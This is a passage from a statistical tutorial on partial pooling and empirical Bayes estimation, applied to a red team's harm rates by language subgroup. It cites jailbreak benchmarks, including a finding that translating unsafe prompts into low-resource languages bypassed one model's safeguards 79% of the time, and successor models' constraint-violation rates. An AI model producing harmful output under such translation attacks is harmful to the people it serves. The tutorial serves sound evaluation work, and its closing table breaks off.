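H is still the highest of the eight, but pooling can change the order when sample sizes differ more. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied a close relative of this method to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its age distribution would predict, with a standard error of 30 points. Pooling reduced that 29% to 3.5%. The next-highest city was 21% above its predicted rate, with a standard error of 4 points. Pooling reduced its figure only to 19%, which put it well ahead of the first city.

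### The zero-variance error

The usual formula for the sampling variance of a proportion, p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i, uses the subgroup's own rate, and software often applies it by default. For G it gives 0 × 1 / 12 = 0, so the model treats G's rate of 0% as exact and gives it a weight of 1.

The damage spreads to the other subgroups. With these variances, the Fay-Herriot equation gives A = 0.0032 and a mean of 7.4%.

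| Subgroup | Direct estimate | Weight, own variance | EBLUP, own variance | EBLUP, variance at overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15% | 0.60 | 11.9% | 14.0% |
| F | 20% | 0.28 | 10.9% | 15.7% |
| G | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.7% |
| H | 30% | 0.13 | 10.3% | 18.0% |

H, which had the highest observed rate, now has a lower estimate than F or D. For rates below 50%, the formula gives a smaller variance to the subgroup with the lower observed rate when two subgroups are of the same size, so the model shrinks high rates toward the mean more than low ones. The mean itself also drops, because subgroups with low observed rates get more weight in it. G's twelve responses count for more than A's two hundred. Both effects lower the estimates for high-rate subgroups, and in red teaming underestimating harm is more dangerous than overestimating it.

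The derivation of the weight shows why a shared rate is the better choice. The mean squared error is an average over all the true rates that the model allows, so D_i should be the average of θ(1 − θ)/n_i over those rates. This average equals (μ(1 − μ) − A)/n_i, which doesn't depend on the subgroup's own result. Solving for μ, A and D_i together gives D_i = 0.085/n_i and A = 0.0043, and H's estimate becomes 16.7% instead of 18.0%. Calculating D_i at the overall rate is therefore an approximation, but a fairly good one here.

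Survey statisticians also get zero variances. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, tried to map wasting, a form of acute undernutrition, among young children in the 115 districts of Zambia. Three districts had no data, and the standard variance formula failed in another 24. Ten of these had only one sampled cluster of households. The other 14 had several clusters with identical rates, most likely because the survey found no wasted children there. In *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025), the variance was missing, zero or close to zero in 12 of 300 areas.

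Wakefield and colleagues fix this by adding a "phantom" cluster to the problem district's data. The phantom has the national urban or rural rate, as appropriate, and an average survey weight. An evaluator could do the same with phantom responses but would need more than one. A single phantom response at the overall rate would give G a variance of 0.0005, still thirteen times smaller than the 0.0062 used above. For a plain sample of yes/no labels, using a shared rate is simpler and avoids having to choose how many phantoms to add.

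### Smoothing the sampling variances

A variance estimated from a small sample is unreliable even if it isn't zero. Survey statisticians therefore usually smooth the variances before they fit the model. The standard tool is a generalised variance function, a curve fitted across all the subgroups that predicts the variance from the sample size, the estimated rate and sometimes other facts about the subgroup. The simplest version sets D_i to a constant divided by n_i.

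Smoothed sampling variances are still estimates. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) warns that the usual error formulas tend to understate the EBLUP's mean squared error because they don't account for this.

Clustering matters more than the choice of curve. If the team drew several responses from each prompt, the analyst should multiply D_i by the design effect. In the running example, a design effect of two in every subgroup (about the value calculated earlier for five responses per prompt) would double all the sampling variances. The estimate of A would fall from 0.0049 to 0.0015 and H's pooled rate from 18.0% to 11.0%. The pooled rate would change both because each direct estimate is less reliable and because sampling noise explains more of the scatter between subgroups.

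Small subgroups rarely have enough prompts to estimate their own design effect. If all of a subgroup's responses come from a single attack template, there is no way to tell from them how much results vary between templates, just as with a Zambian district that has one cluster. The analyst can use the average design effect from the larger subgroups instead, which is a reasonable but untested assumption. Wakefield and colleagues mention an analysis of Bangladesh that approximated the design effect to fill in missing variances, and they comment that nobody had validated the method.

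### Transforming the rates

Another approach is to transform the rates so that their variance no longer depends on the rate itself. Fay and Herriot worked with the logarithm of income. For proportions, the common choices are the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), and the arcsine transformation:

z_i = 2 arcsin(√p_i), with variance of about 1/n_i

The logit is undefined at a rate of 0%, so it can't be used for G without adjusting the data, but the arcsine is defined there. Applying the same moment equation to the arcsine-transformed rates and converting the results back gives 3.0% for G, 14.2% for F and 15.2% for H.

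These are all lower than the estimates on the original scale, and there are two reasons to treat them with caution. First, the variance formula is inaccurate for small samples with rare harm. Efron and Morris, who used the arcsine for batting averages, checked that it worked well with 45 attempts and success rates between 15% and 85%. For twelve responses at a harm rate of 8.1%, the true standard deviation of z_i is 28% larger than the formula gives. The model therefore gives G's 0% too much weight, which is a milder form of the zero-variance error.

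The other problem is that reversing the transformation on the best predictor of a transformed rate does not give the best predictor of the rate itself, as Pfeffermann explains for the logarithm. *Bias Corrected Variance Stabilizing Transformation for Small Area Estimation* (2025) derives a correction for the resulting bias, but the derivation assumes that many of the subgroups have at least moderately large samples. For subgroups of ten or twelve responses, it seems safer to keep the rates on their original scale and use a shared variance, or to model the yes/no labels directly.

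### Estimating A from a few subgroups

The weights depend on A, and eight subgroups provide little information about it. The Fay-Herriot equation is one of several ways to estimate A. A simpler method, which Prasad and Rao published in 1990, compares the plain variance of the direct estimates with their average sampling variance. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the value of A that makes the observed rates most probable under normal distributions, after allowing for the estimation of μ. The table shows the results of these methods and an adjusted version of REML, explained below, for the running example. Every D_i is calculated from the overall rate.

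| Method | A | Typical spread of true rates | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REML | 0.0026 | 5.1 points | 13.9% | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Fay-Herriot equation | 0.0049 | 7.0 points | 15.7% | 5.7% | 18.0% |
| Prasad-Rao | 0.0070 | 8.4 points | 16.6% | 4.9% | 19.9% |
| Adjusted REML | 0.0077 | 8.8 points | 16.9% | 4.7% | 20.3% |

The first three methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to large deviations in small subgroups. Prasad-Rao counts every subgroup's squared deviation equally, so H's 30% has a strong influence. The Fay-Herriot equation gives less weight to subgroups with a large sampling variance, and REML gives them even less. According to *General Unbiased Estimating Equations for Variance Components in Linear Mixed Models* (2021), the Prasad-Rao estimator has almost no bias when there are many subgroups, while the other two have small biases that the analyst can calculate.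 With many subgroups and normal distributions, REML is generally the most precise. These results don't show which method is best for eight subgroups, and an evaluator should choose one before seeing which gives the most convenient answer.

The data are compatible with a much wider range of values for A than the table suggests. If the model is right and the distributions are normal, the left-hand side of the Fay-Herriot equation follows a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom, so it lies between 1.69 and 16.01 in 95% of samples. Values of A from 0.0004 to 0.035 put it in that range. H's pooled estimate would be 9.8% at the lower end and 26.7% at the upper end. A single subgroup can also have a large effect on the estimates. Dropping H, while keeping the other sampling variances as they are, reduces the estimate of A from 0.0049 to 0.0019 and F's pooled rate from 15.7% to 12.3%,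 although F's own data are unchanged.

The estimate of A is sometimes exactly zero. If the left-hand side of the Fay-Herriot equation is already below m − 1 at A = 0, no positive value of A solves the equation. Datta and Ghosh describe the usual convention of setting A to zero in this case. Every weight is then zero, and every subgroup gets the same rate, even one with 200 responses of its own. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that the true rates are equal. For example, if eight subgroups of the same size have a between-subgroup variance equal to their sampling variance, the right weight is one half, but the Fay-Herriot estimate of A would still be zero about 16% of the time.

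Adjusted REML avoids this by multiplying the likelihood by A before finding the maximum, as *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026) explains. The product is zero at A = 0, so the maximum must lie above zero. The adjustment also pushes the estimate upward, substantially so when there are few subgroups. In the running example, it triples the REML estimate from 0.0026 to 0.0077, although that estimate was already above zero. Adjusted REML makes sense as a safeguard against zero estimates in an automated analysis, but with eight subgroups the adjustment strongly affects the weights.

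Even a good estimate of A tends to produce too much pooling when m is small. The share of weight on the mean is D_i/(A + D_i), and because A is in the denominator, underestimating it raises this share by more than overestimating it lowers the share. If all the sampling variances are equal, and we ignore cases where the estimate of A would be negative, the estimated share averages (m − 1)/(m − 3) times its correct value, which is 1.4 times for eight subgroups and 1.02 times for a hundred. Carl Morris proposed correcting this by multiplying the estimated share by (m − 3)/(m − 1). The correction raises H's estimate from 18.0% to 21.4% and lowers G's from 5.7% to 4.1%.

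A fully Bayesian analysis deals with the problem more directly by averaging over the plausible values of A instead of picking one. The evaluator must then choose a prior distribution for A, and with eight subgroups that choice will influence the answer. Whichever method the evaluator uses, the report should give the estimate of A and show how the pooled rates change under at least one alternative.

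### James-Stein and empirical Bayes estimation

The idea that pooling unrelated estimates could improve all of them taken together came as a shock in the 1950s. Charles Stein showed that the obvious way to estimate several means, which is to use each group's own average, could be improved on whatever the true means were. In 1961 he and Willard James published a specific formula. For m groups with the same known sampling variance D, the version that pools towards the average of the groups, p̄, is

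estimate_i = p̄ + (1 − (m − 3)D/S) × (p_i − p̄)

where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the p_i from p̄. The fraction (m − 3)D/S is an unbiased estimate of D/(A + D), the share of weight on the mean. James-Stein is therefore the EBLUP for the case of equal sampling variances, as Datta and Ghosh show, with Morris's small-sample correction already built in.

The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the true rates come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance A, Bayes' rule gives the BLUP as the average of θ_i once p_i is known. Ordinary Bayesian analysis would choose μ and A in advance, but empirical Bayes estimates them from the full set of groups, which for this model gives the EBLUP.

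The theorem was surprising because it needs no such distribution. With four or more groups, normal errors and equal known variances, the James-Stein formula has a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates for every set of true means. The means could be a mix of batting averages, crop yields and harm rates, as long as the analyst scaled the estimates to have equal variances. If the means were far apart, though, the gain would be negligible, because S would be large and the formula would hardly pool. Fay and Herriot extended the method to unequal variances, which every red team will have, but Datta and Ghosh note that the extension does not necessarily keep the exact guarantee.

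In the baseball data from the first section, pooling reduced the total squared error to 28% of the error from using each player's own early record. This figure comes from the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, which calculates D at the overall batting average, as the running example does with the overall harm rate. Efron and Morris, working on the arcsine scale, found a similar ratio, and their pooled predictions were better for 15 of the 18 players.

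### Lower average error, higher error for some

Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom pooling did worse. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him as an extreme case. Their formula predicted .290 for him, but he went on to hit .346. Anyone who followed baseball knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional, but the model treated him as a draw from the same distribution as the other players.

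Every claim that the EBLUP is best relies on that assumption. The sampling variances must be right, the sampling errors must average zero, and the subgroup effects must be unrelated draws from a distribution with a single variance. Even then, the EBLUP is best only on average over subgroups, so it can make a large error for one subgroup while slightly improving the estimates for the others.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation of ten groups, nine with true means between −0.81 and 1.89 and one with a true mean of 4, all with a sampling variance of 1. Across a thousand repetitions, pooling reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine ordinary groups, but it nearly doubled the outlier's average squared error, from 1.08 to 2.04. For m groups, Efron and Morris put the worst-case error for a single group at about m/4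 times the error of its direct estimate, which would be twice the error with eight groups.

With the mean and weight from the worked example, whether pooling improves the estimate for H depends on how extreme its true rate is. If the true rate is 30%, the pooled estimate has a typical error of 13.3 percentage points, slightly better than the direct estimate's 14.5. If it is 40%, the pooled estimate is worse, at 19.1 points against 15.5. Even at 30%, the pooled estimate would average 18%, understating the harm rate by 12 points, while the direct estimate is roughly as likely to be too high as too low. Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, so the EBLUP isn't optimal for a red team that cares more about missing a dangerous subgroup than about raising a false alarm.

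An extreme subgroup can also make the estimates for the other subgroups worse. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that such subgroups considerably reduce the overall benefit of James-Stein estimation. They inflate the estimate of A, so the model pools the ordinary subgroups too little, while still pulling the extreme one too far towards the mean. Efron and Morris limited the second effect by capping how far any estimate could move from the group's own data. With one such cap, the prediction for Clemente was .334, close to what he actually hit.

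## Choosing what links the subgroups, and what pooling gained in tests

The EBLUP moves each direct estimate towards a prediction, which so far has been the mean of all eight subgroups. Using known facts about the subgroups can make that prediction better or worse.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, simulated 200 related averages with 20 labelled observations each. Pooling towards a good predictor cut the mean squared error from 3.142 to 0.273, in units of 0.001, while pooling towards a flawed one raised it to 3.817. The EBLUP is partly protected against a poor predictor, because the large residuals raise the estimate of A, which shifts weight back to the direct estimates. With few subgroups, though, the estimate of A is too unreliable for an evaluator to count on this protection.

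### One predictor in the running example

Suppose the developers trained the AI model on little text in languages D, F, G and H and on plenty in the other four. If the analyst adds this difference as a predictor, the Fay-Herriot model has a separate mean for each set of four. The target in the equation for A drops from 7 to 6 because the analyst now estimates two means. The solution is A = 0.0022, less than half the earlier value, and the means are 15.9% for the languages with little text and 6.4% for the others.

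| Subgroup | Direct estimate | EBLUP, no predictor | EBLUP, G has little text | EBLUP, G has plenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| F | 20% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| G | 0% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| H | 30% | 18.0% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Estimate of A | | 0.0049 | 0.0022 | 0.00006 |

G's estimate doubles, from 5.7% to 11.7%, although its data are the same. In the last column, the evaluator puts G with the well-covered languages instead. A falls almost to zero, and D's estimate rises to 17.7%, even though D's own 60 responses have a rate of 15%.

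That second classification fits the data better because it sorts the languages by their observed rates. The tiny value of A then makes the pooled estimates look far more certain than they are. An evaluator who had already seen the results might be tempted to adopt this classification, so the evaluator should set the dividing line between "little" and "plenty" before the test. With eight subgroups, the data can probably support only one predictor.

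### Exchangeability

Pooling assumes that the subgroups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the evaluator would expect the same of them if their labels were shuffled. The true rates don't have to be similar. Li and Ignatiadis point out that exchangeability lets an analyst share information across problems without limiting how much the problems differ.

Once the model includes predictors, only the subgroups' departures from their predicted rates have to be exchangeable. H can have a higher predicted rate than A, provided there is no further reason to expect H's rate to lie above its prediction.

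A subgroup that has had special treatment breaks the assumption. If the developers had added a filter for questions about biological weapons, the low harm rate on that topic would be a poor guide to the rates for fraud or self-harm. If the filter covered several topics, the evaluator could include it as a predictor. If it covered only one, the evaluator would do better to estimate that topic separately, since a predictor that applies to a single subgroup reproduces that subgroup's direct estimate.

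Some subgroups may also resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Yavuz and Kaplan note that the standard models use a single between-subgroup variance to set how far every subgroup is pooled. An evaluator can relax this by nesting subgroups in families, with one random effect for the family and another for the subgroup. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for grouping languages this way, as it reports that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. However, estimating an extra variance takes more than eight subgroups.

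### Harm topic and language as predictors

Harm topic is an obvious predictor because some topics produce far more unsafe responses than others, at least for unmodified prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the unsafe rate for these prompts ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under jailbreak attacks, the range narrowed to 14.78%–22.66%, and the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%. A topic effect learned from unmodified prompts would therefore mislead an evaluator testing the model under attack.

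A common alternative is to merge small topics, which is complete pooling within each merged category. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) drops espionage and tax evasion, which had 18 and 26 attacks, and merges self-harm into hate speech, so self-harm no longer has its own rate. Partial pooling would have kept a separate estimate for each of the two topics, with the hate speech results influencing the self-harm estimate only as far as the data supported it.

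Early evidence strongly linked harmful output to low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe prompts into such languages raised the rate of bypassed safeguards on one model from under 1% to 79%. In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content.

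Newer models don't follow this pattern consistently. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test by Deng and colleagues on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low- and high-resource languages was within one percentage point. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts on 61 model configurations, and 22 were least safe in English. Across all configurations of xAI's Grok, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

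*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, in English alone and in four languages together, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, scoring 0.12 lower on the full set than in English, while two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.16 lower in the other three languages than in English.

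An evaluator can still use language resources as a predictor, but should estimate the coefficient from data on the model under test, not from older research. A team testing several models together needs to let the coefficient differ between them, because a shared one could average a positive effect for one model with a negative effect for another and predict harm rates poorly for both.

### Embeddings, confidence and judge scores

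Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so prompts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Nobody has to decide which topics belong together. But similar subjects don't guarantee similar harm rates. For example, a chemistry homework question and a request for a nerve agent recipe share much of their vocabulary. An embedding also contains hundreds of numbers, far more than a regression on a few dozen subgroups can use without strong penalties on the coefficients.

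A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Confidence is closely related to accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but less directly related to harm, because a model can be as confident in a refusal as in a harmful answer.

A closer substitute is the average score that a model judge gives to a subgroup's responses, including those that no person has labelled. Kawano and colleagues tried this on user satisfaction with AI conversations. The judge's scores correlated with users' ratings at only 0.40 for single responses but at 0.93 for the averages of 63 subgroups, because errors on single responses largely cancelled out. Averaging won't remove the error if the judge consistently misses harm in one language.

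Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that averaging the corrections for a judge's errors across tasks causes bias when those errors differ between tasks. Their method uses every task except the target to estimate how judge scores relate to human labels, then corrects the result with the target's labels. They prove that in large samples this improves on the tuned correction PPI++ only if the relationship is nonlinear; if the judge's scores just need shifting or rescaling, the other tasks don't improve the estimate.

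### Results from an earlier or different model

A red team that has tested a previous model can use each subgroup's harm rate on that model to help predict the new model's rate. Kawano and colleagues tested this approach on accuracy rather than harm rates. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from a random tenth of 9,324 benchmark questions, about 27 per type. They repeated the sampling 100 times and compared the estimates with phi-4's accuracy on the full set.

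| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Direct | 8.2 points |
| Pooled towards a common mean | 8.0 points |
| Pooled using an earlier mathematics model's accuracy | 7.8 points |
| Pooled using an earlier small general model's accuracy | 7.2 points |
| Pooled using the average accuracy of earlier models | 6.7 points |
| As above, with adjustment for question difficulty and nested task types | 5.9 points |

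Pooling towards a common mean barely helped, probably because accuracy varies widely between task types. Most of the improvement came from the predictors. The two earlier models that were used singly predicted phi-4's answers to individual questions about equally well, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, but the general model predicted subgroup averages much better. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its pattern across task types was unlike phi-4's.

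Safety behaviour may carry over from one model to its successor less reliably than accuracy does. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found lower violation rates in five of nine successor models and higher rates in four. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused by default much less often than their predecessors. The regression can account for these changes in the overall level because it estimates the new level from new data. The predictor fails if the pattern across subgroups changes, such as when developers fix the model's behaviour in the languages with the worst results.

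Borrowing information from a different model carries the same risk. *ProEval* (2026) transferred information from existing evaluations to new benchmarks, which gave more accurate estimates than random sampling on six of nine datasets. When the new model behaved unlike the earlier ones, it was hard to learn anything useful from them.

Kawano and colleagues also offer a way to choose between predictors after collecting the data. The analyst splits each subgroup's sample into five parts, fits each candidate model to four of them and compares its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. In a test with about 108 labels per subgroup, noise in those direct estimates made the chosen model's error look four times as large as it was. After a correction for this noise, the reported error was 7% too high. H's ten responses would give only two per part, so a red team with samples that small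 has to choose its predictor mainly for reasons it had before collecting the data.

### Subgroups with no data

If a red team has no responses in a language, the pooled estimate is the prediction. For a ninth language in the running example, adding the training-text predictor would change that estimate from 10.1% to 15.9% or 6.4%, depending on how much training text the language has. These figures count G among the languages with little text.

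The prediction is imperfect because the language departs from the predicted mean, with variance A, and because that mean is itself uncertain. Before allowing for uncertainty in A, these give a typical error of 6.1 points for a new language with little training text, compared with 7.6 without the predictor. Collecting a few responses is worthwhile. Without a predictor, ten responses would reduce the typical error from 7.0 points to 5.4 if the mean and A were known.

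The evidence on untested subgroups is limited. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for each AI model's safety, each prompt's difficulty and each language, then used it to predict responses in a language they had left out. The AUC for that language was 0.875, which is good, though lower than the 0.940 in the ordinary test. The AUC is the probability that the statistical model ranks a randomly chosen safe response as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so it measures only ranking. Much of the ranking could come from knowing which prompts and AI models are risky, and the predicted harm rate for the language could still be too high or too low.

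Another option is to have an AI model simulate the missing data. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) compares simulation with partial pooling for a survey, including segments the survey never reached. As its title says, partial pooling gave better estimates than the simulated answers did. Kawano and colleagues consider it an open question when to trust predictions for unseen subgroups.

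A subgroup may also lack data for a reason that affects its harm rate. If the team skipped a language because it could find no fluent speakers, the developers may have had the same difficulty when they trained the model to refuse. The language would then not be exchangeable with the ones the team tested, and its predicted harm rate would probably be too low.

### The test by Fogliato and colleagues

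Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of pooling for AI evaluation in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They estimated the accuracy of four small language models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, divided by topic or task into between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. They drew 1,000 samples from each dataset, each with at least ten questions for the smallest subgroups, and treated the accuracy on the full dataset as the truth.

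Each time, they calculated three estimates. The direct estimate was the subgroup's own accuracy. The regression estimate was a synthetic estimate from boosted decision trees that used embeddings, model confidence and indicators for the model and the task. The empirical Bayes estimate combined the two with the same weight formula as the EBLUP, but the regression prediction did not have to be linear.

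A flexible regression creates a problem for the weights. If the analyst fits it to all the subgroups, it can partly reproduce the noise in each subgroup's observed rate. The residuals then look too small, the estimate of A is too low, and the pooled estimate relies too heavily on an overfitted prediction. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this by cross-fitting:

1. Split the subgroups into two halves.
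2. Fit the regression to the first half only.
3. Predict the rates in the second half, estimate A from the errors of those predictions, and combine each prediction with the direct estimate.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

No subgroup's own result then influences its prediction. But with the running example's eight subgroups, each regression would be fitted to only four, so a simple regression with the degrees-of-freedom correction in the Fay-Herriot equation makes more sense.

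On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression estimates. Their 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those of the direct estimates, and in most cases contained the true value at least 90% of the time. This coverage is an average over subgroups and doesn't apply to each one individually.

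In a separate experiment, Fogliato and colleagues gave every subgroup the same sample size. The table shows the median ratio of each method's mean squared error to that of the direct estimates, so values below one are improvements.

| Responses per subgroup | Regression | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

Regression alone becomes a poor choice as the samples grow, while empirical Bayes keeps a modest advantage. With ten responses, the size of H's sample, the reduction was 19%, which is useful but much smaller than the reduction from doubling the sample.

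Pooling was less accurate than direct estimation in one case, the BIG-bench tasks that required an exact written answer. The direct estimates had a mean squared error of 1.0 (in units of 0.001), compared with 1.6 for empirical Bayes and 19.5 for regression. Empirical Bayes did worse than the direct estimates because it gave the regression slightly too much weight. On the other two sets of written answers, empirical Bayes was the most accurate of the three.

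Fogliato and colleagues removed one group of predictors at a time and refitted the regression to see which mattered. Removing the model indicators or the confidence scores increased the error most, while removing the embeddings or the task features made little difference. The regression predictions varied between models but hardly at all between tasks for the same model, so most of the gain came from something close to pooling each model's results towards that model's own average. In contrast, Kawano and colleagues found that a common mean barely helped for phi-4. An evaluator can't assume that either result will apply to a new set of subgroups.

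### Other tests, and how far they apply to harm

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) had already used a similar method in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, to estimate how well AI systems perform for small groups of people defined by combinations of attributes such as race, age and sex. Their regression penalizes large coefficients, which pulls the subgroup estimates together. It was considerably more accurate than direct estimation, and Fogliato and colleagues found it about as efficient as empirical Bayes. Clinical researchers face the same problem with subgroups of patients, and *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which pooling substantially reduced the mean squared error.

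These averages include some subgroups whose estimates got worse. In a test on Amazon reviews, Li and Ignatiadis combined pooling with a well-trained predictor and cut the mean squared error from 24.3 to 3.3 (in units of 0.001), but about 19% of the individual estimates were no better than the direct ones.

The number of subgroups matters too. Fogliato and colleagues also tested their method on tables of personal data. On two datasets with fewer than ten subgroups each, empirical Bayes beat the direct estimates but did worse than regression alone, perhaps because there were too few subgroups to fit the regression and estimate A properly. The running example has only eight subgroups, so the same concern applies.

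Fogliato and colleagues tested language models such as Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B, which are now old and far weaker than current ones. That probably matters less than their choice to measure accuracy, since the formula for combining the direct and regression estimates is the same for weak and strong models. Accuracy is often in the middle of the range, whereas harm rates are often close to zero, so small samples often contain no harmful responses. In those samples, their variance formula for accuracy would lead to the zero-variance error. A red team that copied their method would need a shared or smoothed variance instead.

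## Modelling each response instead of subgroup totals

The models so far use only each subgroup's counts of harmful and total responses. A red team's log usually contains more information about each response, such as the prompt, the type of attack and the attempt number. A response-level model, which survey statisticians call a unit-level model, uses these details.

The individual records help when something that affects harm varies within a subgroup. If every response in H had the same chance of being harmful, the evaluator would need only the total, three out of ten. But the team may have tried mostly disguised requests in one language and mostly plain ones in another, and a subgroup-level model would treat the resulting difference in harm as a difference between languages. The team may also have sent some prompts many times and others once, and a subgroup-level model needs a design effect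 to allow for that.

### The nested-error model

The best-known response-level model comes from the work on crop areas in the 1980s. Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988), in *An error-components model for prediction of county crop areas*, estimated the area under corn and soybeans in 12 Iowa counties. They had farm survey reports for a sample of land segments in each county, along with satellite readings. For response j in subgroup i, their nested-error model is

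y_ij = x_ij′β + u_i + e_ij

Here x_ij describes the individual response, u_i is the subgroup effect with variance σ_u², and e_ij is the remaining variation between responses, with variance σ_e². The EBLUP of the subgroup's rate is

estimate_i = X̄_i′β + γ_i(ȳ_i − x̄_i′β), with γ_i = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²/n_i)

The weight γ_i is the one from the Fay-Herriot model, with σ_u² in place of A and σ_e²/n_i in place of D_i. The analyst no longer has to supply the sampling variance from outside, because σ_e² can be estimated from the scatter of responses within subgroups. *Small area estimation using nested-error models and auxiliary data* (Harter, 1983) had already shown that the predictor has the form of a James-Stein estimator. In Iowa, the predictor's standard errors were considerably smaller than those of the usual survey regression method.

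The formula uses two averages of the predictors: x̄_i is the average over the collected responses, and X̄_i is the average over the population the rate refers to. Suppose that plain requests produce harm 5% of the time and disguised ones 20%, and that the evaluator wants the rate for an even mix, which would be 12.5% in a typical language. If eight of H's ten requests were disguised, the model would predict a 17% rate for that sample, and H's observed 30% would be 13 points higher. With H's earlier weight of 0.39, the estimate is 12.5 + 0.39 × 13, or 17.6%. Ignoring the uneven mix would make the gap 17.5 points and the estimate 19.3%.

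A linear model suits crop areas much better than rare yes/no outcomes. Suppose G's twelve requests in the same example were split evenly between plain and disguised. Its subgroup effect would be 0.44 × (0 − 12.5), or −5.5 points, so the model would predict a harm rate of −0.5% for plain requests in G. The model also assumes that σ_e² is the same everywhere, but the variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), which is more than three times as large at 20% as at 5%. Finally, the model adds the same number of points to every request in a subgroup, so an extra five points would double the rate for plain requests but raise the rate for disguised ones by only a quarter.

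### The logistic mixed model

The standard remedy is to model the log-odds of harm:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = x_ij′β + u_i, with u_i normal, mean 0 and variance σ²

Every predicted rate now lies between 0 and 1, and the rate determines the variance. A subgroup effect multiplies the odds. With u_i = 0.7, the odds roughly double, which raises a rate of 5% to 9.6% and a rate of 20% to 33.5%.

*Semiparametric small area estimation for binary outcomes with application to unemployment estimation* (Chambers, Salvati and Tzavidis, 2016) describes how Britain's Office for National Statistics uses this model. The Labour Force Survey for 2000 had about 169,000 respondents, but only 75 of the 406 local authorities had direct unemployment estimates precise enough to publish. The office fits the logistic model, estimates each authority's u_i, and calculates a probability of unemployment for everyone the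 survey did not reach. It then adds the observed and predicted unemployed and divides by the population. Chambers and colleagues call this the conditional expectation predictor, but "plug-in predictor" is a more descriptive name, because the method inserts a single estimate of u_i as if it were the true value.

An evaluator has to change one step because an AI model that refused a request once may comply the next time, whereas a survey respondent is either unemployed or not. If the harm rate is defined as a probability, the evaluator should average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts in the target population, including those already tried.

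The evaluator must know the predictors for that whole population. If they are all categories, such as attack type, the evaluator needs only the share of the population in each one. *Estimation of finite population proportions for small areas* (2023) addresses populations with few useful predictors on record. It fits the logistic model to a small sample that has the outcome, then predicts the outcome for everyone in a much larger sample that has only the predictors. A red team could similarly label a few hundred responses and predict harm for thousands of prompts it has written but never sent.

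### Plugging in one value or averaging over many

The plug-in predictor is simple but slightly biased when harm is rare. Below 50%, the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities bends upwards, so an error that makes u_i too high changes the rate by more than an equal error that makes it too low. The average rate over the plausible values of u_i is therefore higher than the rate at the central value.

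The empirical best predictor takes that average. Write L_i(u) for the probability of the labels observed in subgroup i if its effect were u. Then

predicted rate = average of p_ij(u) × L_i(u) / average of L_i(u)

where both averages run over the normal distribution of u. Jiang and Lahiri (2001), in *Empirical best prediction for small area inference with binary data*, developed it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. It has no closed form, and Chambers and colleagues say that this is why statistical agencies tend to prefer the plug-in version.

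The table below shows the difference for a model without predictors. It uses a central log-odds of −2.4 and σ = 0.7, which give an average rate of 9.9% and a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points between subgroups, close to the earlier estimates for the running example. The plug-in predictor uses the most probable value of u_i. The last two rows are for the beta-binomial model, explained next.

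| Method | G (0/12) | H (3/10) | Subgroup with no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0% | 30% | none |
| EBLUP from the Fay-Herriot model | 5.7% | 18.0% | 10.1% |
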